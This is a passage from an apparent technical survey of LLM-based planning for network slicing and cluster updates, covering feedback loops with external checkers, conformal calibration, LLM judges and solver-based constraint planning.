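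### Simulated results and the radio testbed

Al-Chaab and colleagues simulated 500 control intervals, with traffic at two and a half times its normal level from interval 200 to 250. These are the shares of latency violations, averaged over five runs:

| Controller | Low-latency slice | Broadband slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | 41.5% | 38.2% |
| Fixed thresholds | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| Highest predicted gain, no feasibility checks | 19.3% | 16.8% |
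| Deep reinforcement learning | 13.4% | 10.5% |
| SlicePlanner without learned rules | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| SlicePlanner without measurement and rollback | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Complete SlicePlanner | 6.8% | 5.2% |

Reinforcement learning here means a controller that learns by trial and error from rewards. The complete system had fewer violations than either reduced version, so both the learned rules and the rollback seem to help. The reduced versions' results are too close to show which part matters more, given only five runs and no published margins of error. The checks didn't reduce throughput. The complete system reached 53.6 megabits a second, slightly more than any alternative.

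The paper's abstract reports that latency violations fell by up to 86% compared with fixed slicing and 50% compared with reinforcement learning. Both figures come from the simulated broadband slice, although the sentence that reports them begins by mentioning over-the-air validation.

The radio testbed is much smaller, with one base station and two commercial 5G devices, each in its own slice. Every second, SlicePlanner checks the last ten seconds of measurements. If packet loss exceeds 1.5%, it shifts radio capacity to the device with the highest loss, and after ten more seconds it decides whether to keep the change. Al-Chaab and colleagues found that SlicePlanner did better on packet loss, jitter (variation in delay) and throughput than a language model acting alone and two methods that relied on historical data.

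The testbed shows that the loop works with real radio equipment, but the researchers didn't report SLA latency violations there, so there is no testbed figure to compare with the 6.8%. The testbed experiment moved capacity between two devices, whereas the simulation changed power and bandwidth for 26.

The paper doesn't break down the remaining 6.8% of violations by cause, but the design suggests several. SlicePlanner acts only after it detects a problem, so some violations occur before any change. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a setting is safe, rollback limits how long the damage lasts but can't undo it. During the traffic spike, which fills a tenth of the run, the affected setting may have no feasible level. SlicePlanner then keeps the current level, even if it is already violating the SLA. Changing two settings together might help in such cases, but SlicePlanner never does this.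 The upper and lower estimates may also be too optimistic, and Al-Chaab and colleagues list calibrating them as future work.

### Calibrating the surrogate's bounds

*Conformal prediction* calibrates such estimates without assuming the surrogate is accurate. It requires $n$ past cases that the surrogate didn't see in training. For each case $i$, a program calculates how far the measured latency exceeded the upper estimate, $e_i = L_i - \hat{L}_i^+$, which is negative if the estimate was high enough. To allow a share $\delta$ of misses, the program sorts these errors in ascending order, takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, and adds it to every future upper estimate.

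With 199 past cases and an allowance of 5%, the correction is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.3 milliseconds, a setting with an upper estimate of 9.1 milliseconds gets a corrected bound of 10.4 milliseconds and fails a limit of 10. The corrected bound covers the true latency with a probability of at least 95%, however poor the surrogate is. But a poor surrogate produces large corrections, which make the checker reject many good settings. A smaller allowance requires more past cases, and at 1% the method needs at least 99 to give any bound.

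The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It no longer holds when conditions change, such as when traffic suddenly rises to two and a half times its usual level. Adaptive versions of the method widen the margin after a miss and narrow it otherwise. They can keep the long-run share of misses near the target as conditions drift, but the margin may still be too small at the start of a spike.

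The planner's own choice can also break the assumption. If it picks the setting with the best predicted result out of five, it tends to pick one whose latency the surrogate has underestimated. A bound that covers 95% of randomly chosen settings may therefore cover fewer of the selected ones. One remedy is to set each of the five bounds to a miss rate of 1%, so that all five hold together at least 95% of the time.

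Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across all cases. If traffic spikes make up a tenth of the cases, the bounds could cover 99% of calm cases and only 60% of spikes and still reach 95% overall. Operators who care most about spikes need to calibrate separately for them, which requires enough recorded spikes.

### Choosing a method and using its result

| Method | Assumptions | Result if they hold |
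|---|---|---|
| Queueing formula | independent arrivals, exponential service times, correct average rates | the share of requests that wait too long |
| Network calculus | an enforced limit on bursts and a guaranteed minimum service rate | a delay bound for every packet |
| Simulation | realistic traffic and an accurate model of the system | an estimate for traffic like the simulated traffic |
| Surrogate model | training data that cover the current conditions and the proposed action | a fast prediction with no guarantee |
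| Surrogate with conformal prediction | past cases exchangeable with the new one | a bound that holds in a chosen share of cases |

An operator can combine these methods, for example by using the queueing formula to discard hopeless plans and a simulator to test the rest with recorded bursts. Network calculus is the only method that can make an SLA check as strict as a core check, but few services meet its assumptions.

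A checker can also return the conditions under which a plan passes, rather than a yes or no. For plan (c), the queueing formula gives a limit of about 319 requests a second. If traffic approaches that rate during the update, the operator can pause the plan just after a new copy becomes ready and before an old one stops. Service A then has five copies, the cluster uses exactly 16 cores, and at 320 requests a second the 99th-percentile wait is about 19 milliseconds instead of 51.

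## Sending a rejected plan back to the model

When a checker rejects plan (a), the operator still has to update service A. The simplest next step is to tell the model that its plan failed and ask for another. Kambhampati and colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. Several checkers test the plan, each against its own kind of rule, such as the budget or the timetable. If every checker for a hard limit accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the checkers' feedback into one message and adds it to the next prompt, and the planner tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

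People don't take part in the repeated prompting. It would take too much of their time, and someone who knows what a good plan looks like can unknowingly steer the model towards it.

### Three kinds of feedback

For plan (a), the message to the planner could take one of three forms:

- a bare rejection: the plan is infeasible;
- the first violation: after action 2, the plan uses 18 cores and the ceiling is 16;
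- all violations with the excess: after actions 2 to 6, the plan uses 18, 20, 22, 20 and 18 cores, up to 6 more than the ceiling.

The last message is the most useful in principle. A shortfall of six cores equals three copies, so the planner can work out that the cluster has room for one extra copy rather than four, which leads to plan (c). But a full list isn't always possible. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the checker has to assume what state follows, and any later violations may result from that assumption.

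Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared kinds of feedback on 100 problems in each of four domains. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and a sound checker judged every answer. They also sent the same prompt repeatedly without feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24.

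| Domain | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | Same prompt 15 times | Same prompt 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Block stacking | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Block stacking, disguised names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and having a sound checker. This fits three of the four rows, but in ordinary block stacking, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 100 problems. Ordinary block stacking is also the domain most like a cluster update, with ordered actions and meaningful names. The feedback there includes the action that can't run and the precondition it lacks.

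The Game of 24 was the only task where the feedback came close to stating the size of the error, because it gave the value of the model's incorrect expression. The model scored 38% with this feedback and 36% when told only that its answer was wrong. Whether "six cores too many" would help a planner more than "too many cores" is still an open question.

### Travel and scheduling results from 2024

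The best-known tests of LLM-Modulo use models now two years old, so their scores are outdated, but the comparisons between set-ups are still informative. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave three models up to ten rounds on four kinds of task. Each cell shows the percentage of valid plans from a single prompt and then from the loop.

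| Task | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itinerary within a budget | 180 | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Route through several cities | 1,600 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends across a city | 1,000 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 1,000 | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

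The comparison of feedback types covered only the calendar task, with GPT-4o-mini. A bare rejection did consistently worse than a full list of objections, while the first objection alone did about as well as the full list. As in the block-stacking result, naming one concrete fault helped, and naming more added little. The messages here also left out amounts. For instance, one named a hotel that broke a minimum-stay rule but didn't include the number of missing nights.

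Changing the options in the prompt sometimes helped more than describing the fault. Deleting hotels that a checker had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's travel score from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several calendar solutions per round raised its score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, but it also meant generating and checking more candidates.

Stronger planners gained more from the loop. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on the same 180 travel requests. Ten rounds raised the share of valid itineraries from 10% to 65% for o1-preview and from 1.7% to 41.1% for o1-mini. The bill for o1-preview rose from $68 to $432, but the cost per valid itinerary stayed just under $4 because the model produced 117 valid itineraries instead of 18. On 110 block-stacking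 problems that need at least 20 steps, seven rounds raised o1-preview's success rate from 24% to 98%.

### Why ten attempts aren't ten independent chances

If each attempt is feasible with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one feasible plan in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, this is about 89%. Real loops usually have a much lower success rate than the formula gives. GPT-4 solved 16% of the colouring problems at the first attempt, so by the formula 15 attempts should have solved 93%, but repeating the same prompt solved 40%.

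Much of the gap arises because requests differ in difficulty. If the planner succeeds 40% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average $p$ is still 0.2, but ten attempts solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% in total. A fault in the prompt has the same effect. If the prompt lists 32 cores for a cluster that has 16, all ten attempts start from the wrong number.

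Feedback can also improve the result. At 1.7% per attempt, o1-mini should have solved about 15% of the travel requests in ten independent attempts, but with feedback it solved 41%.

Feedback can also make the planner alternate between plans that break different limits. Suppose the checker reports that plan (a) uses too many cores. The planner responds with plan (b), which stops an old copy before each start. This passes the core check, but the queueing formula predicts waits above 50 milliseconds, so the checker's next message is about waiting times. The planner then goes back to starting all the new copies first. Each message is correct but mentions only one limit, and the planner needs to consider both together to arrive at plan (c). Rules for travel plans are linked in a similar way. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, point out that changing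 a hotel affects both transport and the budget, and cost and accommodation were among the most frequent objections in their tests.

The basic set-up in the scheduling experiments made such circles more likely. Each new prompt contained the original request, the latest plan and its faults, but nothing from earlier rounds. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output. If a plan recurs, the next prompt is therefore the same, and the model will probably repeat its earlier response. When Gundawar and colleagues kept older rejected plans in the prompt, accuracy improved, with little further gain beyond ten plans. A controller can also compare each plan with the earlier ones and, if it finds a repeat, ask for a different approach or stop.

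Ten failed attempts don't prove that a request is impossible, and the planner may not detect impossible requests either. Once the attempts run out, the system needs a fallback or a solver that can prove no plan exists.

### Testing candidates on a live cluster

*A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Verified Kubernetes Network Policy* (Mahmood and Song) describes NetPolAgent, a 2026 system that applies the loop to network policies, the files that specify which containers in a Kubernetes cluster may exchange traffic. Kubernetes accepts any well-formed policy, even one that leaves open the connections it was supposed to block, so NetPolAgent bases its final verdict on connection tests in a small cluster instead of a language model's review. A program first checks whether Kubernetes would accept the file. It then installs the policy, starts small client and server containers, and tries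 to connect them. A language model still comments on each candidate, but it can't override the test results.

The system allows up to five rounds. A repair step changes only the fields named in the error report, because rewriting the whole policy often brought back mistakes the model had already fixed. Over 1,410 requests, the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters) rose from 77.8% without repair to 97.2% with it. Llama 3.2, which is similar in size, rose from 73.8% to 96.6%. Two much larger models passed every time, and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) never produced a valid file.

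It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from repair. Mahmood and Song also report that in the complete system, 92.2% of Qwen's policies and 95.1% of Llama's passed before any repair. Those figures should be close to the 77.8% and 73.8%, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, repair added no more than about eight percentage points.

The tests also don't check whether the policy matches the operator's request, because the program derives the expected result of each connection from the candidate policy. If the operator asks for port 443 and the model writes port 80, the policy passes as long as the cluster enforces port 80. Only the language-model critic compares the policy with the request.

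### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts an infeasible plan with probability $f$ and never rejects a feasible one. A share $p$ of all attempts is feasible and passes, and a share $(1-p)f$ is infeasible and passes anyway. The infeasible share of accepted plans is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p}.$$

For $f = 5\%$, this is about 17% if the planner gets one plan in five right, and about 1% if it gets four in five right. A checker that is adequate for a good planner can therefore be dangerous for a poor one.

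If attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change the share of accepted plans that are infeasible, but it produces more accepted plans of both kinds. At $p = 0.2$, a single attempt yields a feasible plan for 20% of requests, an infeasible one for 4% and no accepted plan for the rest. Allowing up to ten attempts raises the first two figures to 78% and 16%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit for computer code, where a few unit tests serve as the checker. Retrying could not remove the wrong programs that pass the tests. Once they counted the harm from those programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

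Impossible requests are the worst case, because every accepted plan is wrong. With $f = 5\%$, there is a 40% chance that at least one plan is accepted in ten attempts. In a mixture of possible and impossible requests, late acceptances are therefore more likely to be wrong than early ones. If half of the requests are easy, with $p = 0.8$, and half are impossible, about 7% of the plans accepted at the first attempt are infeasible. By the fifth attempt, the planner has solved nearly all the easy requests, and more than 97% of the newly accepted plans are infeasible.

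These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are random. But a program makes the same mistake on the same plan every time, so $f$ is the share of this planner's infeasible plans that the checker wrongly accepts, and a new planner changes it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes. The stronger model can still be safer. If $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while $f$ doubles to 10%, the infeasible share of accepted plans falls from 17% to 2.4%.

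### Feedback that leads to a blind spot

Suppose the checker leaves out the ten seconds that an old copy takes to shut down, as the scheduling formula did for plan (c). The planner schedules a new copy to start five seconds before an old one stops. The checker rejects the plan and reports an excess of two cores for five seconds. The obvious repair is to start the new copy when the old one stops. The checker accepts this version, but the real cluster uses 18 cores for the ten seconds that the old copy takes to shut down.

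A planner without feedback could also have chosen that timing by chance, but a precise message makes that choice likely. The message leads the planner to a plan that only just passes the check, where a small error in the checker's model matters most.

A second check reduces the danger if its results are never sent back to the planner. It could be a simulator that includes shutdown times and runs only on plans that passed the first check. If it misses 5% of the infeasible plans that reach it, the infeasible share at $p = 0.2$ drops from 17% to about 1%. The drop is much smaller if both checks share a fault, such as the same wrong ceiling. The second check also loses its value if every failure goes back to the planner for another try, because the loop then selects for plans that wrongly pass both checks. A plan that fails the second check should go to a person or trigger the fallback.

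The experiments in this section can't show how large the effect is. Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring programs as checkers, so the same code gave the feedback and awarded the score, and a plan with an error the code missed would have counted as a success. NetPolAgent's pass rates have the same weakness. Gundawar and colleagues also had to correct the calendar benchmark's scoring program, which recognised only one answer even when several slots were free.

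### Language models as judges

If no formal checker exists, a language model can judge its own plans or another model's. The results for GPT-4 were mostly poor. In tests by Stechly and colleagues, self-critique lowered its graph-colouring score from 16% to 2% because it rejected 96% of the correct colourings. In block stacking, self-critique raised its score from 40% to 55%, but GPT-4 accepted 19% of the wrong plans. Using the formal checker VAL instead raised the score to 87%.

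The best evidence for self-critique comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, which a Google DeepMind team published in December 2025. With self-critique, the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on block-stacking problems, almost as high as the 91.5% it reached with VAL's verdicts. On parcel-delivery problems, its score rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with VAL.

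Most of the improvement came from the wording of the critique prompt, which gave the model the formal rules and numbered instructions for checking the plan action by action, as a plan checker would. On problems with up to seven blocks, this prompt led to a final score of 79.5%. Without the formal rules, the score was 74.4%. When the team also removed the numbered instructions, it fell to 64.0%. With only a general request to verify the plan, it was 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique.

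The loop with VAL solved 92.7% of the test problems with up to seven blocks, and the operator would know which ones had failed. With self-critique, about 20% of the final plans were wrong, and the model had probably accepted most of them. Newer models may close much of this gap.

Repeated judgments help if their errors differ. In the DeepMind study, the score was 79.7% with a single critique and 84.5% with two critiques that both had to approve the plan. Five critiques with a majority vote did no better than two. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that extra judges that tend to miss the same errors can make wrong answers more likely to pass. Suppose each judge accepts a certain kind of bad plan 60% of the time. A majority of three judges then accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%.

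A judge is much less risky where its mistakes can't break a hard limit. Kambhampati and colleagues leave hard limits to sound checkers and let language models assess style and preferences, such as whether an itinerary has enough variety. For service A, the checkers could discard every plan that exceeds 16 cores or misses the SLO, and a judge could then choose the plan that causes the night shift the least work. A bad choice would give the shift more work, but the update would still stay within 16 cores and meet the SLO.

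A judge can also save time as a first filter. NetPolAgent's critic takes less than a second per policy, while the cluster tests take about eight seconds. Policies that the filter wrongly accepts still go through the tests, but when it wrongly rejects one, the model has to try again. The filter is therefore useful only if wrong rejections are rare, and in graph colouring GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct answers.

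## Leaving the final choice to a solver or a fixed program

Repeated prompting works only if the model eventually writes a feasible plan. Engineers can avoid depending on this by giving the model a smaller job, such as supplying preferences to an optimiser, writing constraints for a solver, or writing a control program before the system goes live. Conventional software then selects the action.

### Preferences from the model, limits from an optimiser

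*Constrained Network Slice Assignment via Large Language Models* (Sudhakara and Rajak, 2025) assigns mobile users' service requests to network slices. Claude only judges whether two requests are alike, for example because both are video streams. Solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then gives the assignment.

Claude's judgement on requests $i$ and $j$ becomes a score $\text{sim}(i,j)$ of 1 or 0. The variable $x_{i,m}$ is 1 if request $i$ goes to slice $m$, and $z_{i,j,m}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ both go there. Request $i$ needs $d_i$ units of capacity and tolerates a latency of at most $\ell_i$, while slice $m$ has capacity $C_m$ and latency $\ell^{(m)}$. Counting each pair once and writing the rules that link $z$ to $x$ compactly, the program is

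$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_m \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(i,j)\, z_{i,j,m} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_m x_{i,m} = 1 \quad \text{for every request } i, \\
& \sum_i d_i\, x_{i,m} \le C_m \quad \text{for every slice } m, \\
& x_{i,m} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \ell^{(m)} > \ell_i, \\
& 2 z_{i,j,m} \le x_{i,m} + x_{j,m} \le 1 + z_{i,j,m} \quad \text{for every pair } i<j \text{ and slice } m, \\
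& x_{i,m},\, z_{i,j,m} \in \{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints place every request exactly once, keep each slice within its capacity, and rule out slices that are too slow. The double inequality makes $z_{i,j,m}$ equal to 1 exactly when both requests share the slice.

Suppose slice A has 10 units and a latency of 50 milliseconds, slice B has 6 units and a latency of 5 milliseconds, and there are four requests:

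| Request | Units | Tolerable latency |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 6 | 100 ms |
| Video 2 | 4 | 100 ms |
| Robot control | 2 | 10 ms |
| Sensor | 2 | 1,000 ms |

Only two assignments satisfy the constraints. The first puts both videos on A and the sensor and robot on B. The second puts video 1 and the sensor on A, and video 2 and the robot on B. If Claude marks the videos as alike, the solver picks the first assignment. If Claude mistakenly pairs video 2 with the robot, the solver picks the second, which is a worse grouping but still within every limit.

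The latency constraint treats each slice's latency as a fixed number, although latency rises with load. The constraint therefore protects the robot only if slice B still achieves 5 milliseconds when full. The objective also favours large groups, since ten similar requests form 45 pairs on one slice but only 20 if they are split evenly between two. An operator who wants to balance the load needs a different objective.

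The experiments give only weak evidence for the method. They use synthetic data and three models from the Claude 3 generation (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). When the models assigned requests directly, they placed nearly all of them, but Haiku heavily overloaded one slice. The main text doesn't give a violation rate for these direct assignments, so it is unclear how much the optimiser improved on them. According to the abstract, Claude's groupings perform about as well as traditional methods that use detailed numerical data, but the paper reports no results for such a method.

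### Constraints from the model, a plan from a solver

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, have the model write constraints instead of preferences. They tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States that includes the 180 travel requests from the LLM-Modulo experiments. Their system works in three steps:

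1. A language model breaks the request into plain-language steps, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2".
2. It translates each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and prices and adds constraints.
3. Z3, a satisfiability solver, searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finishes, it either returns a plan or proves that the constraints conflict.

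These are the percentages of requests that received a plan satisfying every rule:

| Method | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, all information supplied | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| o1-preview alone, all information supplied | 10.0 | – |
| Mistral Large with solver | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 with solver | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 93.3 | 93.9 |

Part of the gain comes from human work. The prompts contain three worked requests and hand-written code for almost every type of step, while the unaided models had no comparable help. The exact wording of the prompts matters less, since GPT-4 with the solver still scored 86.7% on the validation set after another model paraphrased them all.

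More recent planners without a solver still score lower on this benchmark than solver-based ones. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which trains several cooperating agents, reports 52.65% on the same test set. On a newer travel benchmark, *TREK* (2026), the best of 15 agents produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of requests, and the median agent for 6.6%.

### When the solver gets the wrong constraints

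Hao and colleagues write that their method is guaranteed to generate a plan if one exists. The guarantee covers only the constraints in the generated code, and it holds only if the solver finishes. Every test request had a solution, but with Claude 3 Opus the method produced no plan for 4.6% of them and a plan that broke a rule for another 1.5%. The solver reached the 30-minute time limit on 1.3% of requests, which explains only some of the missing plans.

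A separate checker with human-written constraints can catch the faulty plans using little compute, but it can't catch a false report that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check.

The approach becomes less reliable when the model has to write more of the formal description. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) gave models one example and asked them to formalise whole planning domains from prose. They also added one sentence to each problem, such as a rule that any move of the red block must be followed immediately by a move of the yellow one. This often halved the success rate, and even Gemini 3 Flash lost around 30%. Overall, models that wrote the plan directly did better than those that wrote input for a solver, with or without the extra sentence. On problems with 50 blocks, Z3 code almost never produced a correct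 plan.

Wrong constraints are hard to detect if the code runs. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, write code for industrial optimisation problems and revise it up to three times. The model repaired 66.7% of the programs that crashed or that the solver judged infeasible, but only 21.4% of those that returned an answer to the wrong problem. *SemOPT* therefore trains a second model to score how faithfully the code matches the description, and uses the scores to guide a search for better code. This raised accuracy on these problems from 47.6% to 64.3%. The abstract reports an average gain of 7.6 points over the best competing method on difficult problems, but this counts a problem as solved if any of several candidates is right. When the scoring model picks one candidate, the gain is 3.7 points.

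*OptArgus* (2026) presents a system of cooperating agents for detecting such errors. Its list of errors includes softening a hard constraint and confusing the amount of a resource with its availability over time. For the cluster, the second error could turn the ceiling of 16 cores into a budget of 9,600 core-seconds over ten minutes. If plan (a) starts its four new copies together and runs at 22 cores for 30 seconds, it uses 8,640 core-seconds over the ten minutes, so the solver could return it as a valid plan.

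Testing with a single set of numbers can miss these errors. In an example from *ORGEval* (2025), a factory model contains a mistaken limit of 40 vehicles. With a production capacity of 80, the faulty and correct models both give an answer of 40 vehicles. With a capacity of 200, the correct answer is 100, but the faulty model still gives 40. Changing one input at a time and comparing the answers with known results can reveal a misplaced limit.

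People can also write the constraints once and have the model only fill in the details. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for itineraries disrupted by a cancelled flight, an unavailable hotel or a closed attraction. The model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a fixed Z3 program finds a new itinerary. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this gave the right result in 97.0% of 500 cases, 125 of which had no feasible revision. It recognised all 125 of those as infeasible with Gemini, but only 68% of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both models used the same Z3 program, so the difference comes from the requirements they extracted.

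### Finding out which limits conflict

When no plan exists, a solver can return a small *unsatisfiable core*, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold. Optimisation researchers call the core an *irreducible infeasible subset* if removing any one constraint would make the rest feasible. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes the deletion filter, a simple way to find such a subset. The filter removes one constraint at a time and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest still conflict, it discards the removed constraint for good. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back.

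In the earlier case with only 15 available cores, suppose the operator asks for a plan that must:

1. use at most 15 cores;
2. keep at least four copies of service A running;
3. keep three copies of service B running;
4. replace every old copy of A;
5. never update A and B at the same time;
6. finish within ten minutes.

Starting another copy would break constraint 1, and stopping one would break constraint 2 or 3, so no plan can begin. The deletion filter discards constraints 5 and 6 because the others conflict without them. It keeps the first four because dropping any one of them resolves the conflict. Dropping one of the first three makes an update possible, and dropping constraint 4 lets the cluster stay as it is. The operator can therefore free another core, temporarily run A on three copies, stop one copy of B, or postpone the update, but giving the update more time wouldn't help.

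This proof covers plans of any length because no first action is possible. Solvers often search only for plans up to a fixed length, and then the proof covers only plans within that limit. The proof also depends on the constraints being correct. If someone mistyped 16 cores as 15, the conflict would exist only in the specification.

A request can contain several separate conflicts, so resolving one may reveal another. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips, 27 of which failed for more than one reason. Their system gives GPT-4 the conflicting constraints the solver found, and GPT-4 looks up alternatives and suggests a change, such as another destination. A simulated user accepts or refuses, and the solver tries again. Within 20 rounds, the system reached a feasible plan in 81.6% of cases, averaged over users with different preferences. It succeeded in 92.3%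 of cases when the user agreed to everything and 61.5% when the user refused to change the budget.

They also tested the system with a limit of ten rounds, and it succeeded in 78.6% of cases with the solver's reasons and 63.7% without them. The version without the solver succeeded in 25.2%, but it had only one round, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution.

A language model can explain a conflict quickly once the solver has isolated it. *OptiChat* (2025) reports that its system took less than a minute to describe and diagnose an infeasible model, while experts with the same isolation tool took 23 to 55 minutes. Choosing what to change is a separate question. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing methods for making the smallest numerical change that restores feasibility, often at the expense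 of users' preferences. For example, the smallest change to a hospital's rota might cancel its most important shift.

### Controllers written before deployment

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, use language models to write programs that divide radio capacity between slices. The models do all their work before deployment. At each time $t$, the program gives slice $i$, which has a guaranteed throughput target, a whole-number percentage $s_i(t)$ of the capacity, subject to

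$$s_i^{\min} \le s_i(t) \le s_i^{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i s_i(t) \le s^{\max} \le 100.$$

Traffic without a guarantee, called best-effort traffic, receives the remaining $100 - \sum_i s_i(t)$.

The language model writes candidate programs, and a simulator scores them on targets met, best-effort throughput and how rarely they change the allocation. The model then revises the best candidates. This search found a 98-line Python program that scored 0.940 in the simulator, compared with 0.930 for the best fixed allocation. None of 144 programs written without the simulator's feedback beat that fixed allocation.

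An engineer can predict the program's behaviour by reading it. The program keeps a running average of channel quality, weighting the latest reading 30% and the previous average 70%. It cuts a slice to its minimum share when the average falls below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings are below 6. If quality drops from 15 to 5, the average after $k$ readings at the new level is $5 + 10 \times 0.7^k$. That is 6.7 after five readings and 6.2 after six, so the cut should come at the sixth, and a test run confirmed this.

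The team then ran the program unchanged on a 5G testbed with two devices, using a digital fingerprint to verify that the file was the same one. One device had a target of 80 megabits a second and a share between 5% and 90%. These are the results when its signal became very weak:

| Controller | Share of the guaranteed slice | Best-effort throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Program written with Claude | 7.9% | 228.6 Mbit/s |
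| Neural network trained by trial and error | 5.0% | 235.6 Mbit/s |
| Best fixed allocation | 35.0% | 158.2 Mbit/s |
| Program written with Gemini | 86.6% | 38.6 Mbit/s |

Each controller ran only once under each signal condition, for about two minutes. The neural network did slightly better than Claude's program, but its rules are encoded in numerical weights and are hard to read. Reading the Gemini program showed that it did so badly because a line at the end of each cycle overwrote the variable that should have triggered the cut, so the cut could never happen.

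Readable code is also easy to correct. In a simulation where the radio link was 10% less efficient than the Claude program assumed, the share of missed targets rose from 2.4% to 79.9%. Changing one line of code to lower the assumed efficiency brought the share down to 2.2%, but also reduced best-effort throughput by 6.3 megabits a second.

The program is only as good as its scoring rule, which gives no credit for partly meeting a target. With 90% of the capacity, the weak device could still receive 37 megabits a second, but under the simulator's formula it receives nothing at the minimum share of 5%. Giving it the minimum share is the best choice under the scoring rule, but a customer who would have accepted a slower connection might disagree. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari note that an agreement paying for partial delivery would favour a different allocation.

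### Solving time, exact models and unwritten goals

Hao and colleagues' solver took an average of 38 seconds per solved validation request, which is acceptable for planning a trip or a nightly update but far too slow for a radio controller that acts every second. Larger problems can take much longer. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (2026) assigns graphics processors to language-model services under limits on memory, delay and cost. Solving its largest problem exactly with an integer program took more than 600 seconds, but changing demand may require a new allocation every five minutes. The paper therefore uses faster approximate methods that track all the limits as they build an allocation. Picking the cheapest option at each step often produced infeasible allocations.

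A solver also needs an exact model, which is difficult to supply for an SLO because waiting times don't follow a simple linear formula. Operators can sometimes precompute a simpler constraint instead. For service A, four copies meet the 50-millisecond target up to about 319 requests a second according to the queueing formula, so the solver needs only the constraint "at least four copies ready". This constraint is no longer valid above that rate or if traffic doesn't match the formula's assumptions.

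A solver can't enforce goals that nobody thinks to write down. In the disrupted itineraries, the Z3 program found valid trips but replaced about a third of the traveller's existing arrangements, because its objective didn't include keeping them. In *TREK*, the best agent satisfied travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. A language model may be able to suggest such needs to the user.

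Conflicting goals also need explicit weights or priorities. *LLMAP* (2025) notes that satisfiability solvers are not designed for multi-step problems with several objectives.

### When a language model still adds something

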